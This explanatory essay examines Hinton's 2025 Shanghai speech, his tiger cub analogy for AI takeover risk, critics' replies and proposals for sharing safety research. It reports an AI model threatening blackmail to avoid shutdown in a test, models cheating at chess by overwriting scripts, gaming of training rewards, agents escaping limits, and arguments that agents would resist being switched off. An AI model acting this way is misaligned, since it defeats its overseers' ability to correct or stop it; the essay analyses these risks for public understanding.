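# Geoffrey Hinton's July 2025 Shanghai speech and the tiger cub analogy

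## How did Hinton come to speak in Shanghai, and why did he expect AI to surpass people?

On 26 July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote speech titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He argued that AI will probably become more intelligent than people and that nobody yet knows how to make sure it will not take control. He compared the situation to keeping a tiger cub as a pet and proposed that countries share research on making AI benevolent, even while they compete on everything else.

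Hinton, then 77, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Hinton helped introduce backpropagation, a method for calculating how each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. According to the biography in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, his group in Toronto later made the breakthroughs that transformed speech recognition and object classification. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

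In 2013 Hinton sold his company, DNNresearch, to Google, and he worked there half-time for the next ten years. Fortune (2025) reported that he left in 2023 because he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI. Noema magazine gave another reason, an "epiphany" that followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. In June 2023 Hinton told a conference in Beijing that "these super intelligences may happen much faster than I used to think" (Synced, *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton*, 2023). A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He had been looking for a way to run language models on far less energy, using hardware that works more like a brain. Comparing this hardware with ordinary digital hardware persuaded him that the digital kind is probably the better learner, and that comparison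 is the core of his Shanghai lecture.

### The conference and the week around it

WAIC, China's main AI event, is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. It takes place in Shanghai every year, and 2025 was its eighth edition, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). More than 800 companies exhibited, and over 1,200 guests attended the opening. The central government backs the event heavily. Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranked official, opened it for the second year in a row, and nobody so senior had attended before 2024, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The programme had a main forum, two plenary sessions and over a hundred smaller forums. Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before,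 so a speech on losing control of AI fit the programme, though few speakers on the subject had such a prominent slot.

On 23 July, three days before the keynote, the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race", which made it an awkward time to talk about cooperation. In the plan, the Trump administration called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies, tighter controls on chips and a push against Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but as part of an American programme.

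The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held a meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, and Hinton signed its closing statement. On 24 July he met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). WAIC ran from 26 to 28 July, and Li Qiang spoke and Hinton gave his keynote on the first morning. The Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) describes Hinton's public dialogue that same day with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

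*WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), a report in a Chinese electronics newspaper, said that Hinton was appearing in China to speak for the first time. Concordia wrote more cautiously that the trip "appears to be" his first visit. But there had been an earlier IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Hinton among those attending but does not say whether he was there in person, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* names him among the 24 people who signed the resulting statement. He took part remotely in the next meeting, held in Venice that September, according to a New York Times report that Portside reprinted. If Concordia is right about the first visit, he must have joined the Beijing meeting remotely too, which seems likely but is an inference.

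Hinton had already addressed Chinese researchers in June 2023, when he gave the closing talk at a Beijing conference where some speakers appeared in person and others by video. The Shanghai speech was therefore not his first to a Chinese audience, though the claim that it was his first in person in China is well supported.

### What Hinton's words were

Hinton spoke in English, but the fullest text of the speech is an edited Chinese transcript that was circulating by the following night, so English readers have to rely on a translation of a translation. Some passages make no sense as written. In one, Hinton seems to say that learning is a matter of the *speed* of connections in a network. Song and Chen also have "speed" here, which suggests that both texts derive from the live interpretation. Hinton meant "strength", as his slides from an older talk show. *Artificial Intelligence and the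 Vector Institute* defines the essence of intelligence, on the biological view, as learning "the strengths of the connections".

The transcript contains other slips of this kind, such as "numbers" where the theory under discussion is about words. It lists low power consumption as an advantage of software that can move between machines, when this is the advantage of brains. Read literally, its account of the history implies that Google has yet to invent the network design on which ChatGPT runs. One change affects the substance of Hinton's proposal. China Daily quotes him in English as saying that the techniques for making AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. The Chinese transcript describes the two sets of techniques as different, omitting both "may" and "moderately".

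Direct English quotations are few. Jin and Qian's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (2025) has the longest run, and some of those sentences read like translations themselves. But Hinton had given versions of this lecture under the same title for nearly two years. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton* offers a full recording from Toronto in October 2023, the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports on another version, and Hinton gave the Bristol lecture on 2 June 2025, less than eight weeks before Shanghai. We can use these versions to correct most of the garbled passages in the transcript and confirm some of the odder ones. For example, the transcript has words that "shake hands", and the same phrase appears in *Frontiers of AI*, a listener's notes from a Toronto lecture in June 2025 (justunsix), so it is not an interpreter's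 invention.

### From a small language model to Lego bricks

Hinton opened by describing two schools that have divided AI research for sixty years. Symbolic AI, the dominant school for most of the last century, held that intelligence is reasoning, which a machine does by applying rules to symbols. The rival school started from biology and held that intelligence is learning, which in a brain means changing the strengths of connections. Alan Turing and John von Neumann favoured the second view, but both died young. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Hinton said he thinks the first school failed because it began with deliberate reasoning, which is distinctly human, and skipped the perception and intuition that people share with other animals.

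Hinton built a small language model in 1985 to try to combine two theories of what words mean. In one theory, which suits symbolic AI, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words in sentences. In the other, from psychology, a word's meaning is a large set of features. Hinton gave Mounk the example of a cat, which is animate, hairy, perhaps domestic and about the size of a breadbox. A dog shares many of these features, which is why the two seem alike.

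The model connected the theories by predicting the next word of a sentence. It converted the preceding words into features, which interacted to predict the features of the next word. When the prediction was wrong, the error showed how to adjust both the weights that determined each word's features and those that determined how features affected each other. According to Hinton's abstract for the University of Bristol, the model stored no sentences, yet it could correctly complete sentences it had never seen. It stored what it had learned about the relations between words in the interactions between their features.

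Hinton regards today's large language models as descendants of this small model, with more words of input, more layers and more complicated interactions. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave at Queen's University in Canada in January 2026, describes the steps in between more clearly. About ten years after the small model, Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton, showed that the method works on real language. Around 2005, computational linguists accepted feature lists as a way to represent meaning. Then Google developed the transformer, a network design in which the features of each word can interact with those of many others at once. Hinton dates the transformer to around 2015, though Google published it in 2017.

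Hinton compared words to Lego bricks to explain to the Shanghai audience how such a network handles a sentence. Just as enough bricks can make a rough model of any three-dimensional shape, words can make a rough model of almost anything. But a word has thousands of dimensions rather than three, and its shape changes to suit the words around it. Each word also has a number of hands, which change with its shape and have to fit the hands of other words. In Hinton's account, understanding a sentence means adjusting all the words until they fit together. A network starts with vague meanings and refines them layer by layer. A second summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), gives an example from his lecture in Hobart. Someone who hears "She scrummed him with the frying pan" knows at once roughly what "scrummed" means, because its meaning has to fit the other words.

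Hinton concluded from this that language models understand language much as people do. Many disagree. The linguist Noam Chomsky has denied that the models understand anything, and Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, said in 2023 that systems that learn only from text have "no knowledge of the underlying reality".

The Lego comparison helps explain what the network computes, but it is weaker as evidence about how people understand language. Hinton's main reason for extending it to people is that these networks began as models of human thought and that no other theory of how people understand language works nearly as well. That may be true, but the best available model can still be inaccurate. The next stage of his argument doesn't depend on people and networks understanding language in the same way, since a system that understood it very differently could still copy what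 it had learned.

### What a brain cannot copy

Hinton uses "digital intelligence" to mean a learned system whose weights can be transferred exactly to any suitable machine. Digital chips run their transistors at high power to keep each one reliably on or off, so the same program behaves identically on every chip that can run it. Hinton calls digital systems immortal because one could destroy every computer that runs a model, keep the weights on tape, and run the same model years later on new computers.

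Biological intelligence gives up that reliability in exchange for using little power. A brain runs on about 30 watts. Its signals vary continuously, its cells all differ slightly, and its connection strengths have adapted to those differences. A complete list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else, because no other brain has the same neurons wired in the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract for a lecture at MIT, Hinton calls this mortal computation: "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge."

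People get round the problem by teaching. The teacher produces sentences, and the pupil adjusts the connections in their own brain until they could have produced something similar. AI developers use a similar method, called distillation, to train one network to imitate another's outputs. In Shanghai Hinton mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has used distillation to transfer knowledge from large networks to small ones. In the transcript, he then goes straight on to say how inefficient the method is, giving a figure of 100 bits a sentence. That figure applies to human speech, although its placement suggests that it also limits DeepSeek's networks. Hinton distinguished the two in the Queen's lecture, according to Stellar Moments' summary. A pupil hears only the word that the teacher chose, whereas a network in training can receive the teacher network's probabilities for all 32,000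 or so possible next words or word-pieces. Even the tiny probabilities are informative. If the teacher network gives "garbage truck" a slightly higher probability than "carrot" of appearing where "BMW" does, the other network can learn something about what a BMW is.

Identical digital copies can share what they learn more directly. If two copies of a network read different books, the first copy's reading might favour raising a particular weight from 0.50 by 0.04, while the second's favours lowering it from 0.50 by 0.01. Averaging the two changes moves the weight to 0.515 in both copies. Repeating this many times for every weight lets each copy benefit from both books. This works only because each weight plays the same role in both networks, which makes the two changes comparable. Two brains don't correspond in this way. With 10,000 copies the gain is much larger, and Hinton compares it to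 a group of students who each take one course but all learn the content of every course.

Developers use this method, or close variants of it, to train large models on many machines at once. Once a chatbot is in use, the copies that talk to different customers generally do not merge their weights. In the transcript, Hinton says the advantage would be even greater for AI agents that act in the world and pool their experience, which is a projection from how training works now.

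### How large is the advantage?

Hinton told the Shanghai audience that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and that speech conveys at most about 100 bits a second. His estimate in the Queen's lecture of roughly six bits a word implies a much lower rate, 12 to 18 bits a second at an ordinary speaking pace of two or three words a second.

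Still, take 100. Suppose a network has one trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number. The full set comes to

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

Reciting it at 100 bits a second would take 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 5,000 years. A data link that carries 100 billion bits a second could send it in less than three minutes.

The comparison exaggerates how much one copy learns from another in a single exchange, because it is based on the size of the whole file. Two copies that pool their learning start out identical, so only the changes are new. The changes also cannot contain more information than the text that produced them, since anyone with the same starting weights, training procedure and text could recompute them.

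If 10,000 copies each read a million words that the others have not seen, then at six bits a word each copy takes in 6 million bits, and together they take in 6 × 10¹⁰. A person speaking at 100 bits a second would need 19 years to convey that much. Averaging loses some of this information, because it blends each copy's changes with those of 9,999 others. No human teacher could talk for 19 years without stopping, so Hinton's point still holds, but 19 years is less than 1/250 of 5,000 years.

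Hinton has given very different estimates of how much better digital systems are than people at sharing information. In the Bristol abstract of June 2025, they were millions of times more efficient. In Hobart the following January, he compared a billion bits with 100, a ratio of ten million to one. That same month, in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), the figure was "billions of times better". These estimates are best read as meaning "enormously better". Digital systems are clearly better at sharing information, and no version of his argument depends on the exact figure.

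Hinton's argument depends more on the step from sharing knowledge to being more intelligent. He often points out that a brain has around 100 trillion connections and a large network perhaps one per cent as many, yet the network knows thousands of times more than any one person. This is good evidence that digital systems can take in more facts, but it does not show that they will reason or invent better than people do, just as memorising a library would not make someone a great scientist. The MIT abstract is more tentative about intelligence than about knowledge: digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

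He addressed the gap more directly in Hobart, when a listener asked how a system that learns from people could go beyond them. He answered with the example of Go. Early programs imitated expert moves and so could not surpass the experts. AlphaGo played against itself, found its own strategies and became unbeatable. Hinton suggested that language models could do something similar by reasoning from what they already believe, noticing contradictions and learning from them, and he thought this had begun. The suggestion is plausible and matters to the case as much as weight sharing does, though it does not appear in the Shanghai transcript. LeCun, who spoke at the same Beijing conference as Hinton in 2023, said then that AI was "nowhere near" human-level intelligence because it could not reason or plan. That was a defensible description of the models of 2023, but it no longer fits the best current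 ones.

Hinton was vague about when AI would surpass people. He told the Shanghai audience that almost all experts expect AI to become more intelligent than people, and in January 2026 he said this would probably happen within the next few decades. He also said in Shanghai that people have no experience of living with anything smarter than themselves, and he used chickens on a poultry farm to help the audience imagine it.

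## What does the tiger cub analogy claim, and does it hold?

Farmers keep chickens in order to eat them, and an AI has no such motive. Hinton therefore had to explain why a smarter AI would take control from people at all. His explanation concerns agents, AI systems that act in the world, for example by buying things with someone's credit card. The argument of the speech, with a few gaps filled from his interviews, runs like this:

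1. An agent needs the ability to form subgoals, aims that it adopts because they help with another aim. A person who wants to get from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport.
2. Two subgoals help with almost any task. One is survival, because an agent can't finish anything once someone has switched it off. The other is control, because control makes everything else easier.
3. People could not rely on switching off an agent much smarter than themselves. It could talk its operators out of it, as an adult can persuade a three-year-old.
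4. That leaves people with two options: train AI so that it never wants to harm them, or get rid of it.
5. Getting rid of it is unrealistic, because AI is too useful and no country could stop the others from building it.

Hinton used the tiger cub to argue that training is the only hope. In Jin and Qian's English version, he compared humanity to someone with a pet tiger. A cub may be cute, but "you must ensure that it does not kill you when it grows up". The owner can "either train it so that it doesn't attack you, or eliminate it", but humanity cannot eliminate AI.

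### From a television studio to Shanghai

The analogy was at least three months old by then. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reported on an April CBS interview in which Hinton introduced the cub as "the best way to understand it emotionally". That claim is modest and fair. He used the cub again on 9 July, speaking by video to a conference in Geneva. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he added, "It's a tiger cub that can already blackmail you."

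One Chinese report of the Shanghai speech replaces the tiger with a lion, which doesn't affect the argument. But it also makes AI, rather than humanity, the three-year-old, which reverses Hinton's point that AI could easily manage people. Its readers would conclude that people can easily manage a childish AI.

### Would an agent resist the off switch?

Hinton's reasoning about subgoals is sound but incomplete. It doesn't require anyone to build in a survival instinct, since he expects agents to work out the value of survival for themselves. But it doesn't establish how strong their incentive to pursue these subgoals would be. An agent booking a holiday would gain very little from seizing a power station, and developers can train agents to accept being interrupted.

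Hinton's favourite evidence is a 2025 test by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. "It wasn't trained to do that," Hinton said in Geneva. Anthropic had invented the engineer's company and the emails, and had left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The test therefore shows that a model can behave like this under pressure, but it is little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) mentions another study, in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's scripts. This is evidence that models use methods nobody intended, but not that they try to survive.

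Since at least October 2023, when Hogg (2023) reported on his interview with the American programme *60 Minutes*, Hinton had been warning that AI could learn to manipulate people. He gave a fuller version of this warning in December 2025, when Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, asked which safeguards he found credible. He dismissed kill switches. A much smarter AI, he said, would only have to tell the person in charge of the switch that without the AI the electricity would fail and the world would starve. He compared this to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which in his view Donald Trump brought about just by talking.

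The three-year-old is a slightly odd example, because parents are cleverer than their toddlers but often can't persuade them. Adults can also take precautions that toddlers can't, such as requiring several people to agree before anyone overrides a shutdown, or making the shutdown automatic. But Hinton's electricity example points to a harder problem. If a society really depended on an AI for its power supply, the AI's warning would be true, and the operators would have a good reason to leave it on even if it didn't manipulate them.

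### A small tiger or a tame one?

A tiger cub is harmless because it is small, so its owner can't tell from this whether the adult will be safe. This is the best part of the analogy, and an assessment of current AI supports it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

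Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a companion review, published in November, of the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concluded that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In Hinton's terms, the cub is growing and its owners are relying on its small size. Both reviews are evidence that the cub's good behaviour so far offers limited reassurance, but not that the adult would be hostile.

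### Where AI is unlike a tiger

Evolution gave tigers drives that no owner can remove, whereas developers choose the training that shapes an AI's dispositions. This is a reason for hope, but it doesn't answer Hinton's argument, which never depended on savage drives. A tiger attacks because it is hungry or frightened. Hinton's agent would take control because control is useful for whatever it was asked to do, so the tiger is a poor guide to how the danger would arise.

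Developers can also examine and change an AI model in ways that no keeper can with a tiger. They can copy it, test it in thousands of invented situations, study its internal activity and change its weights, and they can do this many times before release. How much this helps depends on how good the tests are, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one.

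The tiger analogy makes the problem look too easy in one respect. Zoos can keep adult tigers safely because the keepers are more intelligent than the tigers. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than the people trying to control it, which is why Hinton also needs his comparison with a three-year-old.

The choice to "train or eliminate" also leaves out containment, which is how zoos keep tigers without taming or killing them. Developers could similarly stop making models more capable for a time, keep them off the internet, restrict them to narrow jobs or decline to release them. Competition makes such limits hard to keep, but they require less than giving up AI altogether, and a restricted AI can still be useful. Hinton seems to accept this in practice, since in October 2026 he signed a letter calling for international containment standards. Containment can fail. Constantin (2026),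 in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. That incident is a reason to doubt existing containment, and perhaps also a reason to improve it before AI becomes more capable.

### LeCun and the cognitive scientists

Yann LeCun objects to this line of thought because he thinks the cub won't grow up, at least not as a language model. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Hinton in Geneva, had spoken to LeCun the day before and raised his objections in the interview. LeCun regarded current systems as useful tools that can't do very much harm, because of the weaknesses in planning and understanding the world that he had pointed out in 2023. He also thought they were unlikely to turn against people, because someone would have to design bad intentions into them.

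Hinton replied that AI was improving on all those fronts and was already very good at persuasion. Thompson then raised a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down on harder logic puzzles. Hinton answered that a person who gives up on a very hard problem can still reason, just not well enough for that problem. He conceded more to LeCun in the Zhao interview, agreeing that a system learns about the world far more efficiently if it can see and handle objects. But he thought text could be enough in principle. A language model that learns only from lists of moves in a game in effect builds a model of the board.

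The objection about capability has become much less convincing over time, but LeCun's point about intentions holds up better. If Hinton is right about subgoals, an agent could become dangerous without anyone designing it to be malicious. That would make takeover possible but wouldn't show that it is likely, which depends on what training produces.

Some critics object to describing AI as having aims. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton told the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026 that people were creating new beings that would soon be much smarter than themselves. According to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026), his appeal to give AI "maternal instincts" set off a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction. If AI only predicts, words like "want" and "instinct"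 are misleading, and a tiger is the wrong comparison.

Hinton had already answered this objection when he told Zhao that a system has to understand a question to predict the first word of someone's reply, so good prediction requires understanding. He also believes that AI is already conscious, which he admits most people reject, but his warning doesn't depend on it. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that a system could reason its way to self-preservation whether or not it experiences anything. A chess program defends its king without feeling any attachment to it. The critics may well be right about the vocabulary, but an agent that acts as if it wanted control would be just as hard to stop as one that did want it.

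### Ten to twenty per cent

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, made the bluntest attack. In September 2026 he said there was zero chance of an extinction-level threat from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *'0 per cent chance'* (2026). He then told the podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that Hinton's estimate of the risk was "not grounded on science". Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang also called the warnings irresponsible.

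Hinton has applied his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent to different events. In December 2024 it was the chance of human extinction within three decades. In the CBS interview it was the chance that AI takes over, which people might conceivably survive. In Geneva he accepted 20 per cent within 20 years, and agreed with Thompson that this meant everyone dying. He told CBS the estimate was a "wild guess", and that experts could agree only that the chance was above 1 per cent and below 99.

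Huang is right that there is no science behind the number. But zero is also an estimate, and a far more confident one, so Huang would need better evidence for it than Hinton needs for his. Saying "all" of the predictions is also an exaggeration. Hinton did say in 2016 that AI would be reading most medical scans within about five years, and he now says he was off by roughly a factor of three. But he told the Guardian in October 2026 that rogue agents now communicate among themselves, which seemed far-fetched to most people a few years earlier.

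In the same interview Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. This is a good answer to the complaint about precision, because a passenger would refuse at 2 per cent as well. It is less good as advice, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, while Hinton argues that people cannot do without AI. On his view, the useful question is how much to spend on making AI safe.

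Huang's practical position is closer to Hinton's than the insults suggest. He told Klein that a lab that cannot control its models should not release them, and he supported using auditors. That would limit deployment, the option missing from the tiger analogy. Hinton's response was personal. Promoting its interview with him on 22 September, the Indian broadcaster NDTV said he had essentially called Huang a profiteer. CINA Radio's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026) reproduced the item. Nvidia makes its money from AI, which is a reason to treat Huang's confidence with caution but does not show that he is wrong.

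### Mothers in place of tigers

"Train it so that it doesn't attack you" is a vague instruction. Hinton was more specific about the aim of the training on 12 August 2025, less than three weeks after the Shanghai speech, when he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

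Hinton proposes building AI that cares about people rather than AI that obeys them. Most developers want an AI that does as it is told, like a very capable assistant. Hinton thinks this cannot last, because a much smarter AI could take over whenever it wanted to, so people will be safe only if it doesn't want to. His model is a mother and her baby, because he knows of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He told Zhao that a great deal of evolution went into this. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it, however clever or able it turns out to be.

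He also argued that such an AI would keep its maternal instinct even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal feelings because they know the child would suffer. This applies the subgoal argument to caring, since an agent that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But an AI with bad values, or even a slightly wrong idea of care, would have the same reason to keep them, so developers would need to get its values right before it was powerful enough to resist correction. Hinton proposed using other AI mothers to control a "rogue AI mother", since he thought people could not restrain one by themselves.

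The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, rejected the idea. According to Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), she would not accept a plan that gives up human dignity, since people make tools to extend their own abilities. The article is a heated repost, so the gist of her objection is more reliable than the wording. It also collects complaints from social media, the best of which is that caring for people does not mean obeying them. A mother who thinks motorcycles are dangerous may forbid her child to ride them, and an AI that was sure it knew best might similarly take away most of what people value out of concern for them.

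This exposes a weakness in Hinton's example. A baby has some influence over its mother but much less than control. It can get her out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Hinton would presumably reply that Li's alternative, a superintelligence that stays a tool, isn't an option. If so, they disagree about whether people can keep control, and Li's appeal to dignity is a reason to try before accepting the role of the baby.

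The Sina article has a biological objection as well. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when

r × B > C,

where r is the degree of relatedness, B the benefit to the one who receives help and C the cost to the helper. A mother shares half her genes with her child, so r is 0.5. A neural network shares none with anybody, so r is zero and the condition fails whenever helping has a cost. But the rule describes what natural selection favours, and developers are free to reward something else. Breeders have produced dogs that guard sheep, to which they are not related at all. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has shown how to train care into an AI and then check that it is there. Hinton himself doubts that "alignment" with human values even makes sense, since people's values conflict, and he compares it to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right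 angles. An AI mother with eight billion quarrelling children would face much the same problem.

### The cub in autumn 2026

Hinton has kept using both images. The NDTV interview in September 2026 had the tiger cub in its headline, and the Sina article in October opened with his warning that humanity is finished once a superintelligent AI cares more about itself than about people. He has also returned to the "alien beings" in the title of the Geneva session, telling the Guardian that people have only "a couple of years to adapt" to them. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a Channel 4 interview on 20 November in which the aliens came up again.

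Earlier that month he spoke in Toronto at the annual Hinton Lectures. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported Hinton's view that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. The main speaker was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback and a member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for the coming year alone. Hinton's 20 per cent over 20 years, spread evenly, comes to about 1.1 per cent a year, so Christiano's estimate is about nine times as high. Both estimates are judgements, and they may not refer to quite the same event.

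Christiano's reason affects the choice between training the tiger and getting rid of it. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which doesn't always mean helping people, and Christiano fears that models are learning to game the grading. If so, more training could produce a tiger that behaves perfectly only when the trainer is watching.

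## Would rival countries share ways of making AI benevolent?

In Shanghai, Hinton proposed an international community of AI safety institutes to study how to train AI to be benevolent, so that it would not want to take control from people or harm them, however capable it became. Each country would do the research under its own sovereignty and share what it learned. He told Jin and Qian at the conference that a country that found a good method would be "very happy to share it" because it would not want AI to take over anywhere.

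Governments would give up less under this plan than in a joint laboratory, since no country would have to hand over its models or let foreign scientists into its data centres. In his Geneva interview two weeks earlier, which Digital Watch transcribed, Hinton had said that such institutes would also make sure the most powerful AIs were benevolent, so that these could control any malevolent ones that bad actors trained. He expected only modest cooperation at first. American and Chinese work on preventing takeover would be the "thin end of a wedge", he said, and "any kind of collaboration" on it would be a good start.

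### Why rivals might agree

Hinton's first premise is that countries' interests conflict on most of the dangers of AI but coincide on takeover. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late* that he thought cooperation unlikely on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos that manipulate public opinion, because countries use these against each other. But an AI takeover would be bad for both the Chinese and American governments, wherever the AI came from.

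The second premise is that the techniques for making AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If so, a country can share its techniques for benevolence and keep the others secret. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* reports that Hinton drew this conclusion in the speech. "Moderately" allows for some overlap between the two, and the proposal can still work if the overlap is small enough.

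### When sharing pays

Suppose countries A and B have each discovered a different method of making AI safer. An AI takeover would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, whichever country's AI was responsible. If either country adopts the other's method, the chance that its own AI takes over falls by two percentage points. Sharing either method therefore reduces the expected harm to each country by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, including the country that gave its method away.

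Now suppose the methods also make AI more useful, so that a country that receives one gains 30 points of competitive advantage and the country that shares it loses 30. The table shows the payoffs in both cases, compared with neither country sharing.

| | Methods only make AI safer | Methods also make AI more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | A 40, B 40 | A 40, B 40 |
| Only A shares | A 20, B 20 | A −10, B 50 |
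| Only B shares | A 20, B 20 | A 50, B −10 |
| Neither shares | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

If the methods only make AI safer, A gains 20 points by sharing them whatever B does, so it doesn't need to trust B or get anything in return. If the methods also make AI more useful, A loses 10 points by sharing them whatever B does. It gets 40 instead of 50 if B shares, and −10 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both keep their methods secret and get 0, though each would have got 40 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

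In general, a country gains by sharing, even with nothing in return, when

d × L > c,

where d is the reduction in the chance of takeover, L is what a takeover would cost that country and c is the competitive advantage it gives up. In the example the balance tips when c reaches 20. Hinton's premise therefore doesn't have to be completely true. If a takeover would be as bad as he believes, L is enormous, and sharing is worthwhile even if it gives a rival quite a lot of help. But governments will use their own estimates. One that thought the method reduced the risk by only 0.2 percentage points would refuse to share it once the competitive cost passed 2.

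### How separate are safety and capability?

The history of training from human feedback casts doubt on the second premise. People compare a model's answers, the developer trains another network to predict which answers people prefer, and the model then learns to produce answers that the network scores highly. Researchers developed this method partly as safety work, because it could teach a model aims that are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model that continued a text into ChatGPT, a product that followed instructions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance. A government that had shared this method purely for safety would have given its rival much of what it needed to build a commercial chatbot.

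Tests of AI can have the same effect. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers look for ways to get the best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

A more general reason to expect overlap is that customers and armies both want AI they can rely on, so a method that made AI trustworthy would also make it more valuable. Benevolence could also make AI less valuable for some purposes, since an AI that avoided harming people would be a poor weapon. Either way, the method would affect the competition between countries, but nobody knows how much, because nobody yet has a proven method of making AI benevolent, whether through maternal instincts or anything else.

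### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers mostly at Western universities and institutes, rated the risks of cooperating in each of four areas of research. They considered whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Their ratings are based on expert judgement, not measurements.

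Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a good area for rivals to cooperate on. This research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim generally doesn't make the model any better. There are still risks, since inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a country that helped design the checking tools could build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

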